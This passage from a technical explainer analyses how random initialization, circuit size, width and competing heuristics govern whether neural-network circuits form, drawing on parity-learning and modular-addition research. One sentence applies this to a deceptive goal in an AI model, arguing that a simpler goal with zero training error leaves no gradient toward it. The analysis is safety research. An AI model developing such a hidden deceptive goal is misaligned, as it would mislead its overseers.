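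Abbe and colleagues classify INAL by how it changes as the number of inputs, n, grows. They call it noticeable if it stays above 1/nᶜ for some fixed c, and negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. For example, 1/n³ is noticeable and 1/2ⁿ is negligible.

### How the correlation shrinks

The standard hard target is a parity. Each input is +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them. Knowing all but one of those k inputs doesn't help predict the output. A parity therefore resembles a circuit behind a coordination barrier, although its parts are inputs rather than components inside the network.

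Let s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ be a neuron's weighted sum of its inputs, and suppose we can write its nonlinear rule as a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + a₃s³ and so on. The term in s contains each input separately, so its correlation with x₁x₂ is zero. The term in s² contains 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, which does correlate with it. For x₁x₂x₃, the first term that helps is the one in s³, which contains 6w₁w₂w₃x₁x₂x₃. In general, a neuron's correlation with a product of k inputs is roughly proportional to the product of their k weights. (ReLU has a kink at zero and can't be expanded in this way, but averaging over all the other inputs smooths out the kink.)

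Standard starting weights for n inputs have a typical size of 1/√n. With 100 inputs, each weight is about 0.1, so the correlation is about 0.01 for a product of two inputs, 0.001 for three and 10⁻¹⁰ for ten, ignoring constant factors. Distinguishing a correlation of c from chance takes about 1/c² examples, which is 10,000 for two inputs, a million for three and 10²⁰ for ten.

For a fixed k, the correlation is small but still noticeable. Abbe and colleagues proved that a product of k inputs has an initial alignment (INAL) of at least about 1/n^(k+1) for ReLU and many other nonlinear activation functions. INAL becomes negligible only when k grows with n.

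### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns yes-or-no targets whose n inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. INAL is measured here for a single neuron with Gaussian weights and a suitable nonlinear rule, such as ReLU. If INAL is negligible, training fails on an extended version of the target, which gives the same answers but has enough irrelevant inputs to bring the total to n^(1+ε), where ε can be any fixed positive number. With n = 100 and ε = ½, the network reads 1,000 inputs, 900 of which don't affect the answer.

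Failure means that the trained network's correlation with the target is still negligible after any number of steps polynomial in n. The result covers fully connected networks of polynomial size, in which every first-layer neuron receives all the inputs. The network can have any depth and any nonlinearity, and its random weights can be drawn independently from any single distribution.

The training method is noisy gradient descent. At each step, it computes the exact gradient over all possible inputs, limits each component to a maximum size A, and adds random noise of size τ. The noise represents the limited precision of real training. Without it, even an extremely faint signal could be usable.

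If INAL is at most about 1/nᶜ, the correlation after T steps is at most about

(γTA√E / τ) × n^(−ε(c−1) / (4(1+ε)))

where γ is the learning rate and E is the number of weights. More weights raise this limit only in proportion to √E, so a moderately larger network can't make up for a negligible INAL.

The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but its formula is too loose to give a usable threshold for any particular network. Suppose that n = 100, ε = 1 and γA/τ = 1, and that a network with a million weights trains for 10,000 steps. The first factor is then ten million, and INAL would have to be below about 10⁻⁵⁸ for the formula to rule anything out.

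### Why the noise wins

Every function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Abbe and colleagues showed that a target's INAL is the sum of the INALs of these products, each multiplied by the square of that product's weight in the target. Products of a few inputs have a noticeable INAL, so a target with a negligible INAL must consist almost entirely of products of many inputs.

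The random start is symmetric across inputs because the first-layer weights all come from the same distribution. So if training can learn a target that depends on the first 100 inputs, it can learn, equally well on average, any target made by shuffling the inputs, including one that depends on a different 100.

Members of this family have little in common because most inputs are irrelevant. With 100 relevant inputs among 10,000, a random shuffle has about a one in 11 billion chance of sending five particular relevant inputs to relevant positions. Two shuffled targets made of large products are therefore almost uncorrelated.

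This leaves training with almost no information about the target. Whatever the network's weights, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with functions that those weights determine. No single function can correlate appreciably with more than a small share of a large family of nearly unrelated targets. For a typical member of the family, the gradient is therefore almost the same as it would be with random labels, and the added noise hides the difference. The weights then change much as they would with random labels, and the differences that build up over the allowed number of steps are too small to notice. Because the random initialization treats every member of the family alike, the original target is no easier to learn than the rest.

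### Too little or not enough

The theorem limits what a network can do without an initial correlation, but a network that has one may still not learn the whole target. For example, suppose the target adds x₁ to a product of 50 other inputs. The INAL is noticeable because of x₁, and the network can quickly learn that term, but doing so does not help it learn the product.

A neuron does not always need to correlate with the target for learning to begin. A neuron that squares its weighted sum has zero correlation with a product of three inputs, yet gradient descent can learn such products. The theorem therefore excludes polynomial activation functions when it measures INAL. Zero correlation for one type of neuron may only mean that a different type should have been measured.

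Abbe and colleagues also compared INAL with actual training, using a two-layer ReLU network with 100 inputs. The targets included the majority vote of all the inputs, the product of three inputs, and a "staircase", the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to a product of nine. The product and the staircase had about a twentieth of the majority vote's INAL, and the network did not learn to predict either well in 100 epochs. Since a product of three inputs has a noticeable INAL, the theorem does not rule out learning it, and longer training might have succeeded. In a further test on three pairs of CIFAR image classes, a large difference in INAL came with a large difference in final accuracy, but three pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

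### How the type of random start changes the answer

The proof does not cover the full parity, which is the product of all the inputs, because shuffling the inputs leaves this product unchanged and so produces no family of different targets. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) found that whether a network can learn the full parity depends on the distribution of its starting weights. With random ±1 weights, a two-layer ReLU network learns it perfectly in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs. With Gaussian weights, noisy gradient descent on a standard two-layer ReLU network stays at chance unless the number of steps grows exponentially.

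If a network's inputs and initial weights are all +1 or −1, each hidden neuron's weighted sum already determines the product of the inputs. With four inputs, for example, each of the terms w₁x₁, w₂x₂, w₃x₃ and w₄x₄ is +1 or −1. If m of them are −1, their sum is 4 − 2m, and their product is +1 when m is even and −1 when it is odd. Sums of 4, 0 and −4 therefore go with a product of +1, and sums of 2 and −2 with a product of −1. The product of the inputs is the same, apart from a sign that depends only on the weights. The output layer only has to learn to compute this product from the hidden neurons' outputs. In one version of the result, a single training step on the output weights is enough, given about d⁴ hidden neurons for d inputs. Gaussian weights all differ in size, so the sum no longer depends only on how many terms are negative.

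*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) bounds the correlation between a product of k inputs and a neuron that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the neuron's weights are Gaussian, the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4). For the full parity of 101 inputs, that is below 7 × 10⁻¹¹. With weights of +1 or −1, the squared correlation is about 0.0016, at least 20 million times larger.

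Shoshani and Shamir also proved that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian initial weights needs exponentially many steps to learn any particular parity that is large enough. For a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden neurons that trains for a million steps with noise of size 1, their guarantee applies only to parities of at least about 2,100 inputs. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities.

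A network with only k + 1 hidden neurons can compute a parity (a product of k inputs), so by the strong ticket theorems a moderately large random network with enough layers contains a close copy under some mask. But the individual neurons' correlation with a large parity is negligible, so the 2022 theorem implies that training can't learn the parity in a reasonable time when there are enough irrelevant inputs.

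The ±1 start is also fragile. Abbe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ±1 weights and proved that learning still works with noise of up to about 1/d but fails when the noise is a large enough constant. In experiments with a four-layer network, some learning still occurred with noise of 0.1 or 0.2 when there were 50 inputs, but not when there were more. Training also failed when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or when a fifth or more of the ±1 weights were set to zero.

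The proof that Gaussian initialization fails uses a different measure, gradient alignment, which is the average squared difference between the gradient for the target and the gradient for random labels. This measure does not require irrelevant inputs, and it applies to any input distribution and any network with a linear output layer. However, the proof works only for a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target, and extending it to the losses developers normally use is still an open problem.

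Two-valued starting weights help only with unusual targets. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, showed exactly which functions of ±1 inputs a fully connected network can begin to learn by noisy gradient descent when its starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero. The function must give noticeable weight to a product of either a few inputs or nearly all of them. No independent, symmetric starting weights work for a product of half the inputs.

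### Architectures with a head start

Fully connected networks start with no information about how their inputs relate to one another. Other designs can start with some, as untrained attention provided in the simplified transformer that Muşat and colleagues studied. Abbe and colleagues suspected that their result would hold for any architecture with a fully connected layer, but they did not prove this. A network with carefully designed starting weights can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves parities quickly.

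Transformers have trouble with parities too. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that, for long enough inputs, almost every random transformer has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Flipping a bit always changes the full parity, so a random transformer almost never computes it. In their experiments, trained transformers also failed to learn it.

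But the same theorem applies to a function that returns the first bit, and transformers learned that one reliably at moderate lengths. The absence of a complete function from random networks is therefore weak evidence that training can't reach it. A function of one input is easier to learn than a product of all the inputs, probably because it leaves a much stronger trace.

### Data that give the target away

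The theorem also assumes that the inputs are perfectly balanced and independent, which real data rarely are. If x₂ and x₃ each average 0.2 instead of zero, the target x₁x₂x₃, averaged over those two inputs, equals 0.04x₁, so a neuron that responds to x₁ alone correlates slightly with the target. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that a small random shift in the average input can make a wide class of hard targets as easy to learn as a linear function. These targets are functions of a single weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, and the paper extends the result to functions of a few ±1 inputs.

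Giving the inputs a nonzero average helps much less when a target has many parts. With 20 inputs that each average 0.2, the product of any 19 of them averages only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The order of the examples can also help. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) shows that SGD can efficiently learn functions of a few inputs when each example is a slightly altered copy of the one before.

A finite training set can speed up learning even when it reveals nothing about the target. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained networks to compute the product of six of their 20 inputs. Training on 16,384 examples took 1,500 steps, while training on all roughly one million possible examples took more than 2,000. Training on the smaller set took about 100 times less computation because each step required less.

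Training first on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit did not depend on information about the target. Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to chance imbalances in the small dataset, which make the output layer's weights grow faster and so strengthen the gradient on the layer below. How quickly a network can use a faint trace of the target therefore depends on the size of its weights as well as on the trace itself.

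### Targets with useful intermediate steps

A target is much easier to learn if some of its parts are useful before the rest are in place. For example, the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easier to learn than the product x₁x₂x₃ alone, which has no part that training can learn first. In a network with 100 inputs, training on the sum can start with x₁, which has a correlation of about 0.1 with a typical neuron. If a neuron's weight on x₁ then grows from 0.1 to 1, its correlation with x₁x₂ rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1, and the same thing can happen again with x₃.

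Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that the time needed depends on L, the largest number of new inputs that training must discover at once. With d inputs and the other training settings held fixed, noisy gradient descent needs at least about d^L steps to learn the target closely. For the bare product x₁x₂x₃ in a network with 1,000 inputs, that is at least about a billion steps. The sum requires discovering only one new input at a time, and earlier work had shown that two-layer networks can learn targets of this kind from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Adding an unrelated easy term does not help, so learning x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ still requires discovering three inputs at once.

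Developers can also supply the missing steps through the training data. In *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns a parity from examples that show every intermediate result. Training then removes these results one at a time until the model gives the answer directly. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this works, even though learning the same parity from answers alone is computationally hard. In related experiments, transformers that tracked a running total became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input as more steps were removed.

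## How long does it take to amplify a circuit with many weak parts?

Even if a random network starts with a weak version of every part of a circuit, the time needed to strengthen them rises steeply with the number of parts. In the simplest model, if every part starts at 1% of its final strength, a four-part circuit takes about a thousand times as long to form as a two-part one. A wider network starts with more candidate parts, but with ordinary random initialization this helps much less than the number of extra candidates suggests. A simpler mechanism that does the same thing can also prevent the circuit from forming.

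### The product model

The model extends the two-number example to k parts with strengths w₁, w₂, …, wₖ. The output P is the product of all the strengths, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − P)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes each part at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − P) × (the product of all the other strengths)

If all the parts start at the same strength ε, they stay equal, and their common strength w follows

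dw/dt = (1 − w^k) × w^(k−1)

The first factor is the remaining error. It stays close to 1 until the circuit is nearly complete, so we can ignore it when we calculate the waiting time. The time for w to grow from ε to about 1 is then

- ln(1/ε) for k = 2
- (ε^(−(k−2)) − 1) / (k − 2) for k above 2

With two parts, w grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it doubles at regular intervals and even a very weak start adds little time. With four parts, the rate is proportional to w³, so halving the starting strength makes each part grow an eighth as fast at first and makes the wait four times longer. The table gives the results for ε = 0.01. The last column lists the number of training steps, which is the waiting time divided by a learning rate of 0.1.

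| Parts | Gradient on each part at the start | Waiting time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 99 | 990 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 333,000 | 3.3 million |

The loss barely changes for most of this time. In the four-part circuit, each part spends half of the time growing from 0.01 to 0.014. For the first 99% of the time, every part is below 0.1 and the loss is within 0.0001 of its starting value. The loss then drops to nearly zero in the last 1%.

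Larger starting values don't solve the problem if there are enough parts. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies the same model with random starting strengths of mean 0 and variance 1, and proves that the number of steps almost always grows exponentially with k. The average size of a Gaussian draw is only about 0.8, so long products of them tend to be tiny. In a circuit with 20 parts, the initial gradient on each part is roughly the product of 19 such draws, typically about 0.000006 in size.

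### From single numbers to directions

In a real network, a part is usually a list of weights, and its strength is its overlap with the direction the circuit needs, meaning how far the list points that way. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so a starting strength of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 dimensions, roughly the width of the internal state in a large language model. If the starting strength ε is 1/√d, the waiting time is about ½ ln d for two parts, √d for three and d/2 for four.

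The two-part case closely matches a problem that Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, solved in detail. The correct output is the square of a weighted sum of the inputs, and a neuron that also squares its weighted sum has to find the right weights. If m is the neuron's overlap with those weights, then with no noise and very small steps it follows

dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²)

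This is the equation for two equal parts, except that everything happens four times as fast. The time therefore grows only logarithmically with d. Each unit of time takes more examples in higher dimensions, however, so the total number of examples is proportional to d log d.

A slightly richer problem has two lists of weights. The network must learn a matrix abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, by adjusting two lists x and y until xyᵀ matches it. With squared loss, x changes in proportion to

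(b·y)a − (y·y)x

The first term pushes x towards a, but only as strongly as y already overlaps with b. The second shrinks x. If a and b have length 1 and x and y point exactly along them, this reduces to the two-number example.

A random start in many dimensions points almost entirely in useless directions, so the loss curve has an extra phase at the beginning. In simulations, the loss first falls as the useless components shrink. It then plateaus while the useful components are too small to have a noticeable effect, and drops suddenly as they speed up each other's growth.

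The plateau also depends on the target matrix's rank, which is the number of such products it combines. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, the plateau disappeared at rank 100, the maximum. One explanation is that each of the network's vectors can move towards any of the 100 target vectors, so it has more chances to start near one. The network's random vectors also together span the whole space, which gives every target vector a substantial gradient from the start. However, the plateau was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1, so the number of chances cannot be the only factor.

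A toy attention head shows the difficulty with four components: query, key and value matrices, and an output matrix that passes on what the head copies. It leaves out softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, and its loss is low only when all four matrices are close to their targets. The useful part of the gradient on each matrix contains a factor that measures how well the others match. At a random start, this factor is close to zero and can have the wrong sign. At rank 2, the loss again stayed on a plateau and then fell suddenly. Changing the signs of any two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so several solutions work equally well, and a random start is probably not far from one of them.

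Matrices can also avoid some of the delay. A single number can change sign only by passing through zero, where the gradients are tiny, but a matrix can usually avoid zero on the way. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25-by-25 matrices from three kinds of random start. The number of steps seemed to grow exponentially with the number of matrices for two of them but not for the third. Further experiments with other targets suggested that such slowdowns are not especially common.

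### What extra width buys

A wider network has more candidates for each part. If a part's starting overlap is normally distributed and training uses the best of n candidates, the part's starting strength grows very slowly with n, roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The best of a thousand draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations and the best of a million about 4.9. If the standard deviation is 0.01, those strengths are 0.032 and 0.049. The table shows the waiting times if every part of the circuit starts this strong.

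| Parts | Best of 1,000 for every part | Best of a million for every part | Speed-up from a million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 5 times |
| 4 | 480 | 210 | 24 times |
| 5 | 9,800 | 2,800 | 120 times |

Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand candidates. Going from a thousand to a million shortens the time to amplify a four-part circuit by only a further factor of about 2.3. Width barely helps in the two-part case, which fits Arnaboldi and colleagues' finding that extra neurons speed up learning in their problem by only a constant factor.

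These speed-ups also require the best candidate for each part to feed into the best candidate for the next. In a random network, the connection between those two candidates is a random weight, so it may be weak or have the wrong sign. Suppose instead that the network contains a million separate chains of four parts. In about one of them, all four parts will start at 1.9 standard deviations or more. The fastest chain will be between three and nine times as fast as a typical one, rather than 24 times.

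Widening a network can make the best starting part weaker. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and each reads a state with 10,000 dimensions, the best neuron's overlap with a useful signal is about 0.039. With a million neurons and a million dimensions, the best neuron beats the typical one by a larger factor, but the typical overlap falls to 0.001, so the best is only about 0.005. Amplifying a four-part circuit then takes about 60 times longer. This would not happen if the useful signals stayed within a small number of directions as the network grew.

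### Normal or long-tailed tickets

In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (Kokotajlo, 2020), Abram Demski argued that how much a larger network gains from having more tickets depends on how ticket quality is distributed. If the distribution has a short tail, as the normal distribution does, networks improve very slowly as they grow, but if it has a long tail, they continue to gain. For example, if the chance that a ticket is stronger than x fell as 1/x², the best of a million tickets would be roughly a thousand times as strong as a typical one, compared with about five times for a normal distribution.

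An overlap is the sum of many small random contributions. Such sums are close to normally distributed, so their tails are short by default, but developers can create a longer tail by choosing a different random initialization. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compute parities of k inputs out of n. They initialized each hidden neuron sparsely, so that it read only s randomly chosen inputs.

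Suppose there are 100 inputs, four of which are relevant, and each neuron reads two. About one neuron in 825 reads two relevant inputs. Such a neuron has an overlap of 0.71 with the direction that weights the four relevant inputs equally. If the weights were instead Gaussian with typical size 0.1, the chance of an overlap that large would be less than one in a trillion.

Edelman and colleagues proved that width can replace data in this setting. When s is larger than k, a neuron that reads s of the n inputs has a chance of about (s/n)^k of reading all k relevant ones. This lucky neuron needs roughly s^(k−1) examples to identify them, instead of n^(k−1). With n = 100, s = 10 and k = 4, one neuron in 10,000 is lucky, and it needs about a thousand examples instead of a million. A wide enough network will contain some lucky neurons. In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000,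 wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. Standard dense initializations gave qualitatively similar results, though the theorems don't cover them.

This is good evidence that a wide network can search many starting points in parallel. But the search gets much harder with more parts. If k is 8 instead of 4, only one neuron in 100 million is lucky.

A commenter on Demski's question suggested that even short-tailed tickets could improve quickly, because the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with network size. If a network with N weights had 2^N independent tickets of normally distributed quality, the best would be about √(1.4N) standard deviations above average, or about 37 for a network with 1,000 weights.

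But the subnetworks are far from independent, because they share weights. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) tests the exponential argument on a task that a network with four hidden neurons can solve. A network with eight hidden neurons contains 70 groups of four. If a four-neuron network failed half the time and the groups were independent, the larger network would fail less than once in a billion trillion runs. If only groups with no neurons in common counted separately, there would be two, and the larger network would fail a quarter of the time. In the experiments, widening the network reduced failures far more slowly than the exponential argument predicts.

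A network that starts with a winning ticket can still fail to learn the task. Martinelli and colleagues took starting weights from which a four-neuron network had learned the task perfectly and added one random neuron. Only about 65% of the enlarged networks succeeded. The added neuron changes the output, and therefore the gradient on the other four. Daniel Filan also objected that the lottery picture went beyond the evidence in assuming that training strengthens a subnetwork that was already good, and Kokotajlo later accepted this objection.

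Martinelli and colleagues prefer a different explanation of why width helps. A small network can get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. Adding a neuron usually turns that point into a saddle, which training can escape. A wide network could then get past a coordination barrier because it has more ways to change, even if no group of its neurons closely resembled the finished circuit at initialization.

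### A rival with one part

The waiting times above assume that the error remains until the circuit removes it. In the earlier example with output ab + c, a one-part rival removed it first. With a k-part circuit and a simple heuristic of strength c, the output is P + c, and the rates of change are

dc/dt = 1 − P − c

dw/dt = (1 − P − c) × w^(k−1)

The heuristic removes nearly all the error within a few units of time.

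We can calculate how much the circuit grows by adding up the remaining error over all of training. The heuristic's growth equals this total, so the total can't be more than about 1. A circuit whose parts each start at 0.01 needs a total of 4.6 to finish forming if it has two parts, 99 if it has three and 5,000 if it has four. When the heuristic has finished growing, each part has grown from 0.01 to only 0.0101 in the three-part circuit and 0.010001 in the four-part circuit, compared with the earlier figure of 0.027 in the two-part circuit. For the four-part circuit to form first, the heuristic would have to grow about 5,000 times more slowly than it does here.

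If the heuristic leaves some errors, the circuit does eventually form. Suppose the heuristic works on 90% of the training examples and contributes nothing on the rest, while the circuit works on all of them. Once the heuristic is in place, only a tenth of the original gradient remains, so the four-part circuit takes about 50,000 units of time to form instead of 5,000. As the circuit grows, its output and the heuristic's add up to more than 1 on the 90%, so training weakens the heuristic. At the lowest loss, the circuit produces all of the output and the heuristic contributes nothing.

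A heuristic therefore delays a many-part circuit if it gets some training cases wrong, and prevents the circuit from developing if it gets them all right. Researchers have measured competition between circuits in trained networks, where it is harder to identify the cases a heuristic gets wrong. A deceptive goal would compete with any simpler goal that produces equally good behaviour in training. If the simpler goal leaves no error, no error remains to drive training towards the deceptive one.

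### Limits of the model

In the model so far, every part starts with the right sign. With random signs, the product starts with the wrong sign half the time. As in the two-number example, the weakest part then has to cross zero before the circuit can form. If three parts of a four-part circuit start at 0.02 and the fourth at 0.01, the circuit takes about 1,700 units of time to form. It takes about 5,000 if the fourth part starts at −0.01 instead. A wrong sign can cause a long delay even when the parts are strong. Shamir proved that if all the strengths start near 1 and the target is −1, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of parts, because the strengths have to pass through a region where their product is tiny.

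Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights, can permanently prevent growth that would otherwise only be slow. If it shrinks each part at the rate λw, a weak circuit grows only when w^(k−2) is greater than λ. Two-part circuits therefore grow as long as λ is below 1, but a four-part circuit that starts at 0.01 decays towards zero if λ is more than 0.0001. With λ = 0.001, equal parts would have to start above 0.032, which only about one random draw in 1,300 does, so width can determine whether the circuit forms at all.

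Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which enlarge the steps of weights whose gradients have been small. In an extreme version, sign descent, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and its gradient determines only the direction. Without noise, the time needed to amplify a circuit then doesn't depend on how many parts it has. At 0.001 per step, a part takes 990 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1, whether the circuit has two parts or five.

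But small batches of data make the gradient noisy, and sign descent amplifies the noise too. In the four-part circuit, the initial gradient on each part is 0.000001. If the noise is a thousand times larger, the sign is right only about 50.04% of the time, and the part moves in the right direction at an average of 0.08% of full speed. That average speed is proportional to the gradient, so amplification is slow again. Shamir suggested that adaptive steps or added noise might avoid the exponential slowdown, but noise did not help the neuron escape its starting point in the problem that Arnaboldi and colleagues studied.

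Adaptive optimizers also make unrelated skills compete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained a network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, giving one a tenth of the other's weight. The network made rapid progress on the lower-weight task only after it had finished learning the other. The lower-weight task took about twice as long to learn in total, although the difference in gradients would suggest ten times as long.

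A simplified model reproduced this pattern with sign descent. The skill with the larger gradient determines the sign of the total gradient for almost every weight, so the other makes little progress until the first skill is complete, and then learns with full-sized steps. In the same model, ordinary gradient descent let both skills learn from the start, but the weaker one took time inversely proportional to its frequency. Adam fell between the two. A many-part circuit might therefore make little progress until unrelated skills are learned, and then form faster than the product model predicts.

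Circuits can also share parts. If training another circuit strengthens a shared part, the remaining parts of the first circuit receive larger gradients. A four-part circuit with one part already at full strength takes about as long to amplify as a three-part one, which is especially relevant to pretrained models. Training the other circuit could also make the shared part less useful to the first.

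The most important limitation is that the parts may be useful on their own. Suppose each part of the four-part circuit slightly improves performance by itself and so receives an extra gradient of 0.001, a thousand times the initial gradient it receives from the circuit. If the extra gradient lasts, the waiting time falls from 5,000 to about 110. This saves more time than choosing the best of a million random starts, even if all the best parts are connected.

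## What decides which starting circuits win in real training runs?

In small networks that researchers have tracked from the first training step, the parts that start closest to a useful direction usually become the strongest. The training data and the learning rule also affect which parts survive, and a circuit that grows slowly can replace one that grew quickly.

### Frequencies that compete inside a neuron

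The clearest case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a number p. With p = 23, 15 + 12 gives 4. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs of numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron has an input weight for each of the 23 numbers and an output weight for each of the 23 possible answers. For a pair (x, y), the neuron adds its input weights for x and y, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by each of its output weights.

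After training, the weights of every neuron form two waves. The input weight for the number j is α cos(ωj + φ), and the output weight for the answer j is β cos(ωj + ψ), where ω = 2πk/23. The frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 11, is the number of full cycles each wave makes over the 23 numbers. The phases φ and ψ give the position of each wave. In trained neurons, the output phase is always twice the input phase.

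A random network already contains these waves in a mixed form. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency, so every neuron starts with all 11 frequencies in random sizes and phases. Training then has to reduce this mixture to one. He and colleagues worked out how each frequency grows while the weights are still small, replacing ReLU with a rule that squares the neuron's sum because it is easier to analyse:

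dα/dt ≈ 2p × αβ × cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p × α² × cos D

D is the misalignment 2φ − ψ. Apart from the factor cos D, this is the product model with three parts, because squaring makes the input wave count twice. A frequency grows at full speed when D is zero and at half speed when D is 60 degrees, and it shrinks when D is beyond 90 degrees. If the two waves start at the same size, D also moves towards zero, faster when the waves are larger, so alignment and growth reinforce each other.

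At this stage, the frequencies in a neuron do not affect one another, and the one that grows fastest comes to dominate the neuron. Small head starts matter a great deal, as in any three-part circuit. If two aligned frequencies start at sizes of 0.011 and 0.010, these equations imply that the second is only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1.

He et al. proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the best-aligned one wins with high probability. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the starting size, as in the three-part model. The proof assumes squaring neurons and very small starting weights. When the starting sizes also varied, the winning frequency typically had a fairly large starting size and a small misalignment. ReLU neurons behave only slightly differently. A ReLU neuron that starts with one frequency mostly keeps it, but weak waves appear at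 multiples of that frequency.

Good starting points are common in this task. With 11 random phases, the smallest misalignment in a neuron averages about 15 degrees, and only about one neuron in 2,000 has no frequency within 90 degrees. So almost every neuron starts with a weak version of something useful. This strongly supports the idea that random networks contain the parts they need, but it depends on an unusual feature of the task. Any set of weights a neuron can have is a sum of the 11 useful waves and a constant. In a task with a few useful directions among thousands, neurons would not be guaranteed such a useful start.

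### How the winners work together

No single neuron can do the addition. The contribution of a squaring neuron to the score of answer j is proportional to cos²(ω(x − y)/2) multiplied by

cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)

The first term is largest when j is the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. If several neurons share a frequency and their phases are evenly spread, the errors cancel when the output layer adds their outputs. Four equally strong neurons with phases of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are enough to cancel both error terms exactly.

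When there are many neurons, their random starting phases are already spread roughly evenly, so training does not have to arrange them. He and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the phases stay evenly spread as the waves align. When every frequency is equally represented, adding the frequencies together leaves a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. As the weights grow, the correct peak rises further above the false ones, until the network gives the correct answer a probability close to 1.

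He and colleagues also built 128-neuron networks directly to test how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters. With all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, the loss was nearly zero. With only one frequency, it was 1.64. With all 11 frequencies and phases from only a fifth of the circle, it was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

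The finished circuit therefore needs many neurons, but early in training each neuron's growth depends only on its own weights, because its errors average out over the training pairs even if no other neuron cancels them. The difficulty is coordinating the input and output waves within each neuron, and random initialization supplies a weak version of both. Extra width helps mainly by providing enough neurons for the errors to cancel, rather than by making a rare lucky neuron more likely.

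Too much competition between neurons can harm training. Squaring neurons often trained badly because a few well-aligned ones grew so fast that they dominated the output, while the rest stayed too weak to correct them. ReLU neurons, by contrast, ended up at nearly equal strength.

### Neurons that race one another

Neurons interfere with one another more directly in image classification. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, trained a network with 250 ReLU neurons to sort small greyscale photographs into two classes, one of airplanes and cats and the other of cars and birds.

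Each neuron has a target direction, which is the pattern of input weights that its gradient pushes it towards. Early in training, this is roughly the sum of the images in one class that activate the neuron, minus the sum of those in the other class. A neuron that is far from its target mostly turns, and as it gets closer it mostly grows. If a neuron's strength is the length of its list of incoming weights times the length of its list of outgoing weights, then before the loss drops its strength is proportional to

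e^(ct cos δ)

where t is time, δ is the remaining angle to the target, and c depends on the learning rate and the images. By the time a neuron that points straight at its target has grown a hundredfold, one that stays 60 degrees away has grown only tenfold.

The growth is exponential because the neuron behaves like a two-part circuit, with its incoming and outgoing weights as the parts. A neuron that starts 10% stronger than another at the same angle stays 10% stronger, so the angle determines which neurons win. In modular addition, where growth follows the three-part model, a neuron with a larger starting size also increases its relative lead.

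Neurons that reach a target first slow the learning of others with the same target, because they all respond to the same remaining error. The early neurons remove most of that error, so the gradient on the others shrinks before their weights have changed much in direction or size.

With 200 training images and very small starting weights, a neuron's angle at initialization largely predicted its final strength. Its angle a little later, before the loss had dropped, predicted it very well. With starting weights of a more typical size, the exponential pattern was less clear, and with 2,000 images it was weaker still. The angle early in training was still a useful predictor in both cases.

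Pinson also explains why predictions from initialization can't be exact. A neuron's target depends on which images activate it, and that set changes as the neuron's weight vector turns. Different groups of neurons also learn at different speeds. In a simple test with four clusters of inputs of different sizes, the loss fell in four separate steps, and the neurons for the smallest inputs aligned last. Judging neurons by their strength at one early moment would have meant dismissing the slow groups.

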